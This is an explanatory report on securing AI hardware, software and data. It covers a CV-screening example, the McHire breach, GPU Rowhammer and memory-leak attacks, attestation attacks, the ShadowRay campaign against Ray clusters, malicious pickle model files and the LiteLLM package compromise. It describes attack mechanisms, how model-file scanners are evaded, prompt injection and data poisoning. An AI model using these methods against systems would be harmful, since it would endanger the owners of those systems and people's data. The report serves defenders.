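# Applying established cyber security practice to AI hardware, software and data, and how risk analysis and assurance set the rigour

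## What established cyber security practice covers and what an AI system adds

Cyber security protects computers, networks, programs and data from people who would read, alter or disable them without permission, and from accidents with the same effect. In 1970, a US Defense Science Board task force concluded in the Ware Report that securing a computer is a problem of system design, and that software safeguards are not enough without hardware, physical, personnel and administrative measures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still quotes the passage in its catalogue of such measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and added new entries to the catalogue in August 2025.

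An AI system is a model together with the hardware, software, data and connections it uses. The model's behaviour comes from patterns in data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. Nearly everything around the model is ordinary computing, such as servers, databases and passwords, so established cyber security practice applies to part of an AI system. An organisation has to work out how much of that practice carries over, where it needs changing and where it fails. It then has to use risk analysis to decide how strong its protection must be, and assurance to decide how much evidence it needs that the protection works.

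### Existing practice plus AI-specific measures

In late 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from sixteen other countries. The guidelines are an international statement of the usual view of what established cyber security practice covers. Their premise is that AI systems have new kinds of weakness, which their makers need to consider alongside the standard threats. They cover design, development, deployment and operation, and at each stage most of the advice would be familiar to a software company, with additions for AI. For instance, suppliers of models should meet the same standards as suppliers of any other software, and the logs that organisations already keep should also include the prompts that users type.

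*A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), published that June by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, recommends that organisations add AI security to the security work they already do. It divides the work into three layers. The foundations cover the computing environment that hosts the AI system. The AI-specific layer covers the model and its data, including attacks such as poisoning, in which somebody plants or alters training data to change how the model behaves. The sector-specific layer adds what organisations such as hospitals or energy companies need. The AI-specific layer is based on the assumption that the underlying hardware is already trustworthy.

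Later advice follows the same pattern. In guidance written with partner agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that use AI to start with their own country's ordinary security framework, and refers developers to the 2023 guidelines. All three documents are expert advice, and none measures how much of the danger the ordinary practices remove.

### A company that screens CVs

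For example, a company might receive several thousand job applications a month and use an AI system to sort them. Applicants upload their CVs to a web page. A language model, which reads and produces text, compares each CV with the job description and returns a score and a short summary. A recruiter sees the applicants in order of score and decides whom to interview. The company downloaded the model, which another organisation had published, and trained it further on its own records of past applicants and hiring decisions.

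| Group | Assets | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors, including the graphics processors that do the model's arithmetic; memory | A processor fails in the last week of a hiring round |
| Software | Frameworks (code libraries for building and running models); the serving code that carries CVs to the model and scores back; model files | An intruder swaps a model file for an altered copy |
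| Data | Training records; incoming CVs; scores and summaries | A stranger downloads the applicants' home addresses |

Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, don't fit neatly into a list of hardware, software and data. They are stored as files and decide what the system does, so they belong with the software. But they are learned from training records rather than written by programmers, and attackers can sometimes recover parts of those records from a model. While the system runs, the weights also occupy the processors' memory, where a hardware fault can affect them. Anyone who copies the files can run the model. NCSC and CISA advise treating third-party weights as untrusted code, because loading such a file can let its author run commands on the machine. They also want developers to publish a cryptographic hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that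 changes if anyone alters the file, so that recipients can check their copy.

The same guidelines count prompts, user feedback, documentation and logs as assets. Logs are easy to overlook, but if the screening system records every input for later investigation, its log will contain a second copy of every CV.

### The basic terms

Security work protects three properties, which NIST defines using wording from US law. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information, so a stranger reading the CVs would breach it. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. An applicant who breaks into the database and raises their own score violates it. Availability means that people who need the system can reach it in time, which they can't do if the server crashes.

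Confidentiality, integrity and availability still apply fairly well to AI systems. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, collects eleven major types of attack on AI systems and maps their effects onto these three properties. Polemi and Praça also count bias and loss of transparency among the threats to an AI system, which stretches the meaning of security considerably. A CV screener that marks down older applicants because past recruiters did so is doing harm, but no one has broken into it, and a password policy would not prevent that harm.

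The other terms describe how things go wrong and what people do about it.

- A **threat** is any circumstance or event that could do harm through the system, a definition broad enough, in NIST's *Cyber Threat* entry, to take in a vengeful ex-employee of the company or a flood in its server room.
- A **vulnerability** is a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. It can lie in procedures as well as machines, by NIST's *vulnerability* definition: the company forgets to close the accounts of recruiters who leave.
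- A **control** is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk, such as a rule that every account closes on its owner's last day.
- A **baseline** is the set of controls an organisation expects as a starting point, before adjusting it to a particular system; the company might require multi-factor login, encrypted disks and monthly updates on every server it runs.
- **Risk** typically combines the harm an event would do with the likelihood that it happens, as in NIST's *risk* entry. The theft of all the CVs would hurt thousands of people, and with old accounts lying open it is not a remote prospect.
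- **Residual risk** is what remains once the controls are in place: with the old accounts closed, a current recruiter could still copy the CVs.

### The established practices

An asset inventory comes first, because an organisation cannot protect a server it has forgotten. For the CV screener, the inventory has to list the machines, the model files, the training records and the prompt that tells the model how to score. Least privilege means that each person and program gets only the access its job requires, so a recruiter can read scores but cannot touch the training records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a further reason for applying this rule to AI, which is that limiting the accounts that can reach the training data and the model leaves fewer ways to poison the data or steal the model. It adds that privileged accounts should expire after a set period of disuse. Network separation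 puts barriers between parts of a system, so that an intruder who gets in through the public upload page does not reach the machine that trains the model.

Secure development means designing, writing and testing code with attackers in mind. NCSC and CISA ask organisations to include AI work in their existing process, and to restrict what an AI component may do when it can change files or send output to other systems. Supplier checks apply the same care to anything obtained from outside the organisation. The CV company is exposed here because it depends on a model whose training it never saw. NCSC and CISA recognise that buyers often cannot judge such components, so they place responsibility on the provider, who should also tell users about any risk it could not remove. Patching means installing fixes for known flaws, and it works because the industry gives these flaws public identifiers and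 software makers publish fixes.

Logging records who did what and when. For AI systems it should also cover inputs and outputs, and the Australian guidance notes that a rapid run of repetitive prompts can indicate an automated attack. An incident response plan sets out who makes decisions, who calls the supplier and how the service is restored. For the CV screener, the plan also needs to cover what to do if the model itself has become untrustworthy, which a payroll system's plan does not.

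### How much of the trouble is ordinary

Ordinary security failures can expose the data in an AI system even when an attack on the AI itself fails. McHire is a recruitment site where a chatbot named Olivia, from the company Paradox.ai, takes job applications for McDonald's restaurants. In June 2025 the security researchers Carroll and Curry spent a few hours testing it, as they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025). They first tried prompt injection, which means typing text meant to make the chatbot follow their instructions. This failed, and the chatbot seemed to keep to a set of prepared replies. Then they found a login page for Paradox staff and entered 123456 as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. The site fetched each applicant's record by number. Their own test application was roughly number 64,185,000, and when they requested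 a lower number, the server sent them a stranger's name and contact details without checking whether their account was allowed to see them.

The researchers put the number of exposed applicants at more than 64 million. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) disputes the scale. It describes the records as chat interactions, most of them without personal information, and reports that the researchers viewed seven, five of which contained candidates' details. The two accounts agree on the mechanism, which did not involve the chatbot's AI. Paradox added that nobody had logged into the test account since 2019 and that the company should have decommissioned it. An up-to-date inventory would have caught that account, as would the Australian rule on disused accounts. A routine code review might have caught the missing check.

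*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a literature review for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology by reviewers from Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, labels each weakness as belonging to AI, to software or to both, according to whether it would exist without the AI. Of the 32 entries in its tables, 6 are labelled software, 15 both and 11 AI alone, so about two-thirds are at least partly familiar from ordinary software. The labels are rough. For example, insider threats are listed under AI alone, although they existed long before machine learning. The count also doesn't show how often attackers use each kind of weakness.

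There is less evidence on how often attacks happen. Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 study of 139 people who work with machine learning in industry, in which most reported attacks concerned the ordinary infrastructure. Evasion, the use of inputs crafted to fool a model, came to 2.1% and poisoning to 1.4%. These figures include only attacks that somebody noticed, and a poisoned model may look like a mediocre one. The study also predates the wide use of chatbots. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) still finds an extensive academic literature on attacks against AI, including AI agents that act on their own, but relatively few documented incidents in operation. It recommends precautions anyway, because of the harm such attacks could do.

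### What learning changes

Most of what an AI system adds comes from the fact that training produces the model's behaviour, which makes that behaviour hard to specify. For the upload page, the company can write down a requirement, such as refusing files above a certain size, and test it. It has no such requirement for the model. It wants good candidates near the top, but has only past hiring decisions in place of a definition of good. This leads to what testers call the test oracle problem, which Polemi and Praça take from draft work by the European standards body ETSI. A tester cannot mark an output right or wrong when nobody knows the right answer beforehand, such as what score a nurse with a two-year gap in her career should receive.

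Model weights are also harder to inspect than code. A reviewer who suspects that the serving code favours graduates of one university can search for the line responsible. If the preference comes from the weights, a very large collection of numbers produces it jointly, so the reviewer cannot trace it to a single line. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that understanding the inner workings of AI systems is often impractical or impossible, and asks organisations to learn a system's limits instead, such as how often it wrongly accepts or rejects.

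AI systems are also harder to repair than ordinary software. An engineer who finds a faulty line of code can correct it, rerun the tests and ship the fix without changing the rest of the program. If forty corrupted training records have altered a model's behaviour, the engineer has no equally dependable way to remove only that change. The Australian guidance recommends restoring a clean copy of the training data from backup and retraining, but warns that such backups can consume a lot of resources. This works only if the company knows which copy is clean. Retraining can also change behaviour that was correct, so NCSC and CISA advise providers to treat major updates like new versions and test them accordingly. A model's performance can also deteriorate when the model itself hasn't changed. For example, if applicants start writing their CVs with AI tools, the new CVs will stop resembling the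 ones it was trained on.

All of these difficulties belong to the model. The company can still patch its frameworks and its servers in the usual way.

### Two senses of rigour

More rigorous security can mean stronger controls, such as separate networks or a second person who must approve every change to the model. It can also mean deeper evidence that the controls work, which can range from a supplier's own statement to months of testing by an outside laboratory. NIST calls the strength of the mechanisms functionality and the measure of confidence in them assurance.

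Paradox (2019) announced in a February press release that it had completed audits for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, an independent auditor's report on a company's controls. It also commissioned annual penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. Krebs on Security (2025) asked how a company with such passwords had passed the audits, and Paradox replied that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to the standards it applied internally. The evidence may therefore have been sound, but for a narrower claim than customers had in mind. An audit of a management system supports the claim that a company has security procedures and follows them, but it does not show whether a particular test account has a guessable password. The penetration tests could have shown this, but they missed the flaw. According to Communications of the ACM,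 McDonald's said afterwards that it was committed to holding outside vendors to high data protection standards, and buyers with that aim tend to ask for certificates like these.

The reverse is harder to document, because nobody writes about untested controls that worked. Suppose the CV company's best engineer isolates the training server, gives only two people access to the weights, adds a filter for hidden instructions in CVs, and then leaves without recording any of it or letting anyone test it. The controls may be excellent, but the company has no grounds for telling an applicant or a regulator that they are.

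Even a willing tester would struggle to assess the filter, because if it stops every attack the tester thinks of, that is still weak evidence that it will stop the next one. NIST observes that assurance becomes easier when designers simplify what the evaluator has to analyse. The company can do little to simplify a set of weights, but it can simplify the code around them. If the serving code accepts only a number from 0 to 100 and a summary of limited length from the model, the tester has far less to check.

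## Memory corruption in AI hardware

Polemi and Praça's framework assumes that hardware is trustworthy. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways that assumption fails, including faults in the graphics processors (GPUs) that run models such as the CV screener's. Most of the faults and their remedies were already known from ordinary computers.

### How repeated access flips bits

DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Each time a program opens a row, the rows nearby lose a little extra charge, which the next refresh normally restores. But if a program opens the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, the charge in a nearby cell can change enough to flip its bit. Engineers call this fault Rowhammer. The program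 never accesses the row where the bit flips, so the usual rules about which program may write to which memory do not stop it.

Researchers have known about Rowhammer in the memory of ordinary processors for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it also affects separate graphics cards. The team tested three NVIDIA processors with error correction switched off, spending about 30 hours on each of four memory banks (the blocks that make up a memory chip) per processor. On the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, they flipped eight bits, with at least one in every bank tested. The weakest cells flipped after a nearby row was opened about 12,300 times within one refresh period of 23 milliseconds. The A100, a server card with a different type of memory, and an RTX 3080 in a laptop showed no flips. The team could not establish why,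 though the A100's built-in error correction may have hidden some flips.

### Why one bit can ruin a model

Four banks of that card hold about four billion bits, so eight flips may sound harmless. The damage depends on where a flip lands. Models often store each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign *s*, five for an exponent *E* and ten for a fraction *F*. For ordinary values, the weight is

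w = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

A weight of 0.03125 (2 to the power −5) is stored with an exponent field of 10 and a fraction field of 0. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes its value.

| Bit that flips | Exponent | Fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (binary 01010) | 0 | 0.03125 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 10 (01010) | 1 | 0.03128 |
| Seventh-lowest fraction bit | 10 (01010) | 64 | 0.03320 |
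| Leading exponent bit | 26 (11010) | 0 | 2,048 |

The last flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position, and trained weights are mostly far smaller than 2, so most of a model's weights are vulnerable to this flip. A model multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. One weight of 2,048 therefore dominates its sum, and the later layers work from the wrong total.

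Lin and colleagues applied four of their bit flips to five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two flips hit the leading exponent bit, and one of these cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. It cut the average across all five models from 71.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing on a test with a thousand categories. The other two flips hit the fraction bits in the table and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.24%.

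The figures are the worst results from 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but an attacker would need far fewer. After eight attempts with one of the exponent flips, the models had lost on average more than 99% of their accuracy. On models with 32-bit weights, the same attack did little damage because none of the available flips landed on the corresponding bit.

The experiment did not include a language model. The arithmetic would be the same for a CV screener with 16-bit weights, but how badly its scores would suffer is unknown. The hash that NCSC and CISA recommend for model files would not reveal the fault, because the fault changes only the copy in memory, not the file on disk. Reloading the model would replace the damaged weights. The company could also score a few test CVs every hour and compare the results with earlier ones, which would catch a collapse like ResNet50's but could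 easily miss a small shift.

An attacker also has to run a program on the same card and get the victim's data placed on a weak cell. To place the data, the Toronto team relied on a popular memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. An applicant who only uploads a CV cannot carry out this attack, but another customer sharing the card in a cloud service might, as might a malicious software package on the company's own server.

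### Error-correcting memory and the attacks that followed

The standard remedy is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to find and repair errors when a program reads it. On these cards, one check byte covers 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. ECC would have corrected all eight GPUHammer bit flips. Lin and colleagues measured a 3% to 10% slowdown in machine-learning programs with ECC on, and put the loss of memory capacity at 6.5%. Systems with this type of card leave ECC off by default because of the slowdown and lost memory. In July 2025, NVIDIA urged customers to turn it on (The Hacker News, 2025).

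In 2026, researchers published three further attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which target the card's page tables instead of a model's weights. A page table records which physical memory each program may use. *GPUBreach* (2026) explains that a bit flip can redirect an entry so that the attacker's program can edit its own page table and so reach all of the card's memory. The Toronto group then used bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host computer, according to The Hacker News (2026).

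GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the host's memory by a different route, which works only if the computer's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can access, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off in default BIOS settings. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 25 cards tested with GDDR6, the A6000's type of memory, were vulnerable. Google offered $600 for the GPUBreach report, but sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser. heise online's *GPUBreach* interpreted the low reward as a sign that Google did not think the danger was great.

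ECC stopped all of these attacks, but it was no longer enough from August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to produce far more bit flips. GPUHammer produced 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, while GPUThor produced about 114,000 with ECC off. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes, which is more than the check byte can repair.

They then turned ECC on, tested four banks of an A6000, and found 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, plus one triple flip that it miscorrected as a single flip, producing another wrong value. A detected but uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. An attacker could cause about one an hour, and with typical cloud repair times the machine would be out of service for 22.7% of the day. They also took over the host computer with ECC on. The silent triple flip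 allowed this even with the IOMMU on, while the detected errors allowed it only with the IOMMU off.

ECC alone therefore no longer protects these cards adequately. It is still worth using, because it corrects single flips and defeats the earlier attacks. GPUThor took about four days of preparation to find usable errors on the A6000, and the team saw no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards it tried, or on cards with two other types of memory, HBM and GDDR6X. But many newer cards have error correction of the same strength, so a better attack might overcome it there too. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that there is no patch, and that the researchers think a complete fix needs new hardware. Candidates include stronger correction codes and memory that counts how often each row opens.

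### Memory that nobody cleared

An attacker can sometimes read another program's data without corrupting memory. *LeftoverLocals*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2024, describes a fault that allowed this on some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. GPUs have a small, fast area called local memory, where programs keep intermediate results. The affected GPUs did not clear this area when one program finished, so the next program could read what was left. The researchers used the fault to spy on another user's conversation with a language model. On one AMD card, their program recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a piece of the model's work, or 181 megabytes for one query to a model with seven billion weights. This was enough to reconstruct the reply with few mistakes. The CV screener's summaries could have leaked in the same way on a shared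 card.

Clearing memory before someone else uses it is long-standing advice. NIST's catalogue includes a control against leaks between users through shared resources, and operating systems routinely clear main memory before giving it to another program. Some GPU makers had not cleared local memory in the same way. Other makers' devices were apparently unaffected. The CERT Coordination Center, which helped coordinate the disclosure, noted that the tests did not find the fault on NVIDIA devices.

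Several GPU makers released updates, but users could do little by themselves. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* explains that programmers would have to add instructions that clear local memory to every GPU program that uses it, then check that the compiler had not removed them. Few tools exist for checking the result. Keeping sensitive work off shared GPUs avoids the problem without these changes or checks.

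### Encrypting data while it is in use

Organisations have long encrypted data on disks and networks. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so whoever controls the machine can read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor encrypt the memory of a customer's virtual machine with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report of the software it loaded, which the customer can check against the manufacturer's certificates before sending any data.

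*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to its cards. The hardware encrypts the connections between processor and card and between cards, and the card releases its keys only after attestation succeeds. The CV company could then use a rented machine without exposing its applicants' data or its weights to the cloud company's staff. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other cards unencrypted, but that the next generation encrypts both.

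In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack on encrypted server memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). They put a device between a server's memory and its motherboard and observed the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The team used this weakness to recover a secret key that the attestations of a fully updated Intel machine depend on.

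With that key, they could sign false attestations for any machine. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, they ran a language model application with no protection, and it still passed the checks.

The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). These requirements exclude remote attackers but not a dishonest cloud operator, whom confidential computing is supposed to guard against. Intel (2025) responded that its product is not designed to resist physical attacks of this type, and AMD takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues see a mismatch, because manufacturers rely on the operator to guard the building, while many customers adopt the technology so that they need not trust the operator. Intel has indicated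 that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

Later work showed that physical access is not always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The chip uses this secret to derive the key that signs its attestations.

One partial defence against the physical attacks is to prove who holds the machine. Ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine, but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's desk. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the owner sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The customer checks this certificate along with the attestation, which adds about five milliseconds. The scheme works only if the owner controls access to the building and buys from trustworthy suppliers, and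 Sakurai leaves both to the owner.

### What carries over and what a cloud customer cannot check

The official advice after GPUThor will be familiar to people who run shared computers. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, told its members that NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC, making sure the IOMMU enforces isolation, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each card. OSG also asked them to add GPU models and memory types to their inventories.

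Isolation, error correction, firmware updates and supplier checks carry over fully to AI hardware because none of them depends on what the card is computing, but they keep their usual limits. Updates dealt with LeftoverLocals on some devices, but OSG warns that a new driver alone does not fully fix a hardware fault like Rowhammer. Monitoring can also miss an attack, because the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

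Cloud customers have a harder problem, because somebody else applies most of these measures. Three of the four cards in the GPUThor study were in the cloud, and the provider gave Lin and colleagues no way to turn ECC on. A customer who rents a whole card may at least be able to read its error counts. One who sends CVs to a hosted model typically sees nothing of the hardware, and cannot check:

- whether ECC and the IOMMU are on;
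- which other customers share the card, and whether anything clears its memory between them;
- who can physically reach the server, and where the provider bought its parts.

The company can ask for some of this in a contract. It can also pay for a dedicated card, which keeps other tenants out of the card's memory, or rent a confidential machine with an ownership certificate. It would still have to take the provider's word for who can open the server.

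## Exposed clusters and unsafe files in AI software

A company can check and change much more of its own software than of a graphics card it rents. The best-documented attacks on AI software have used weaknesses familiar to any website administrator, including a control panel without a password and stolen credentials for publishing a package. Model files are a less familiar danger, and some can run commands on the machine that opens them.

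### Why Ray had no login

Training a large model often takes more than one machine. Ray, an open-source framework maintained by the company Anyscale, spreads AI work over a group of machines called a cluster. A developer sends Ray a job, which can be any program or command, and Ray runs it on the cluster. Jobs arrive through the same network port as Ray's dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach that port could run commands on the machines.

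Security researchers reported Ray's missing login in 2023, along with four other flaws. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed that this one was a vulnerability. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains that Ray is designed to run whatever code it receives from anyone who can reach the dashboard, so strangers should be blocked at the network around the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it and neglect to isolate their clusters. It still promised to add one later as an extra layer of protection.

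Anyscale's argument works for clusters on a closed network, but many were not on one, partly because of how people installed them. Oligo Security, which sells application security products, found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing groups of servers, encouraged users to expose the dashboard on every network interface. Ready-made installation templates did the same. Users who followed these instructions could easily end up running Ray without the closed network that Anyscale's argument assumed.

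The dispute also hid the flaw from people who were looking for it. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* labels it as disputed and gives the maker's position that Ray is only for strictly controlled networks. According to Oligo Security, many scanning tools ignore disputed entries, and this one had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An organisation could install every Ray update, find nothing when it scanned its servers and still have an open control panel.

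### What the attackers gained

On 26 March 2024, Oligo Security disclosed that attackers were already using the flaw, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. Oligo named the attacks ShadowRay and had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. The earliest trace was a remote-control connection that an attacker opened on 5 September 2023, before the flaw was public. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targeted sectors.

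Most of the clusters contained remote-control connections or programs that mine cryptocurrency. Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power the attackers might have reached were worth almost a billion dollars. The attackers may have earned far less. In one mining pool, they ranked 148th out of 3,216 miners.

Any intruder could also read secrets stored on the clusters, including passwords for live databases, private keys for other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Job histories showed that attackers had copied files of password hashes. Tokens for Hugging Face, a website where people share models, would have let an attacker replace a company's published models and so reach everyone who downloaded them. Oligo warned that intruders could alter models during training, but reported no cases.

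If the CV company retrained its model on a cluster like this, a stranger with no knowledge of machine learning could copy the applicants' records and the model weights with a few commands.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second wave of attacks, which Oligo detected in early November 2025. Different attackers had been using the same flaw, possibly since September 2024. Their malicious job got a list of the cluster's machines from Ray and then ran on each one. Infected clusters searched the internet for other open dashboards and attacked them. The attackers limited the miners to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while the miners were using them.

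Every 15 minutes, the infected machines fetched the attackers' latest code from GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab removed the account on 5 November. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November they opened a new account within two hours.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. An intruder could reach 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets through another server. Lumelsky and Elbaz also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first wave of attacks. Some of these were decoys set up to attract attackers, and an exposed server is not necessarily compromised. But attackers were still getting in through the same open port two years after the first attacks, so written advice to isolate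 clusters had not been enough.

### Controls that would have stopped ShadowRay

A firewall rule blocking internet access to the dashboard's port would have stopped both waves at the first step, as would a server in front of the dashboard that required a login. Other ordinary controls would have limited the damage. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights and kept passwords where any job could read them, so least privilege would have left less to steal. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown addresses would have cut the miners off from their pools.

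There was no patch, so an organisation needed a rule that applied whether or not the maker acknowledged the flaw. For instance, its baseline could require every administrative interface to have a login and stay off the public internet.

Anyscale added optional authentication in Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. When enabled, it requires every machine and user in the cluster to present a shared secret token. A second vulnerability entry soon appeared because authentication was off by default. The CVE Program, which runs the system of public vulnerability identifiers, rejected the entry on the basis of the maker's own security model, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). A supplier's statement that its product has no known vulnerabilities can therefore depend on how the supplier defines the product's proper use.

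Another flaw weakened the case for relying on network protection alone. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, written for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) explains how a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to send commands to Ray on the same laptop. The browser was already inside the protected network, so a firewall around that network would not have blocked the commands. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and gave US federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Ray 2.52.0 had already corrected it, and a token would also have stopped the attack.

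Anyscale has since moved towards authentication by default. Ray's token documentation lists version 2.59 as the first with tokens on by default for local clusters, and 2.61 as the first for all clusters. Version 2.59 came out on 2 October 2026, according to pepy.tech's *ray* page. On Ray's *Security* page, the developers still tell users to keep clusters on a closed network as well as using tokens.

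### Model files that can run code

Python programs often save data in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. One instruction looks up a function by name among the code installed on the machine, and another calls that function with values from the file. Legitimate files use these two instructions to rebuild complicated objects such as arrays. An attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating system commands, and give it a command that sends the machine's passwords to a server.

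Python carries out that command while it loads the file, before the model has scored any CVs. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a model that works normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building models, has long used pickle for its model files. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources, but people now routinely download models from strangers.

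Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this danger. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a text header, which lists each block of weights with its name, number format, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no instruction for looking up or calling a function. The security company Trail of Bits audited safetensors in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

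Another remedy is PyTorch's restricted mode for loading pickle files, which allows only a short list of functions. This mode became the default in January 2025. A few months later, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in earlier versions a malicious file could run code even in the restricted mode. Using a format that cannot execute code is more dependable than restricting how an executable format is loaded. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends both measures and finds that they rarely have significant downsides.

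Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. A safetensors file can also contain poisoned weights.

Many organisations scan model files instead of refusing pickle. A scanner reads the instructions without following them and looks for the names of dangerous functions. It can miss an attack in several ways:

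- **Unlisted functions.** Python and its add-on packages contain many functions that can run a command indirectly, and a scanner may not have all of them on its list.
- **Damaged files.** In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. Their authors had used an unusual type of compression and broken the pickle data after the malicious part. Python follows the instructions in order, so it ran the attack before it reached the error.
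- **Content in the weights.** Attackers can hide pieces of malware among the numbers, where antivirus software may not look, for other code to reassemble later. A hidden behaviour that the model learned in training is not code at all, so a scanner has no function name to find.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that the effectiveness of such tools can be hard to verify. Instead of relying on a scanner, the CV company could open a downloaded pickle file once, on an isolated machine that holds no secrets, and convert it to safetensors. It would then record the new file's hash and set its servers to load only safetensors files.

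### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many different language models through one interface. The CV company might use it to pass CVs from its web application to the model. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain the route as LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief understood it a few days later:

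1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code.
2. LiteLLM's automated build system had not pinned Trivy, meaning fixed it to a known version, so it ran the compromised one.
3. Every step of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the scanner could read them.
4. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI.

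The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and private keys, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. Installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the code, as Willison (2026) noted in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, while in version 1.82.7 it ran only when a program imported the package. The attackers had not touched LiteLLM's public source code, so a reviewer who read it would have found nothing wrong.

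Dholakia and Jaff say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and is probably more reliable because PyPI's staff run the site and imposed the quarantine. In that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. At the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, they would have installed LiteLLM roughly 260,000 times. PyPI therefore estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetch the newest version automatically. The number of downloads does not show how many organisations lost secrets, because one company's build system can download a package many times a day.

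People who had pinned an older version were safe. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they included users of its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with fixed versions of its components. PyPI recommends pinning each package with its hash and waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. Either measure would have kept the malicious versions out. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises organisations to scan for known vulnerabilities and exempt urgent updates from the wait.

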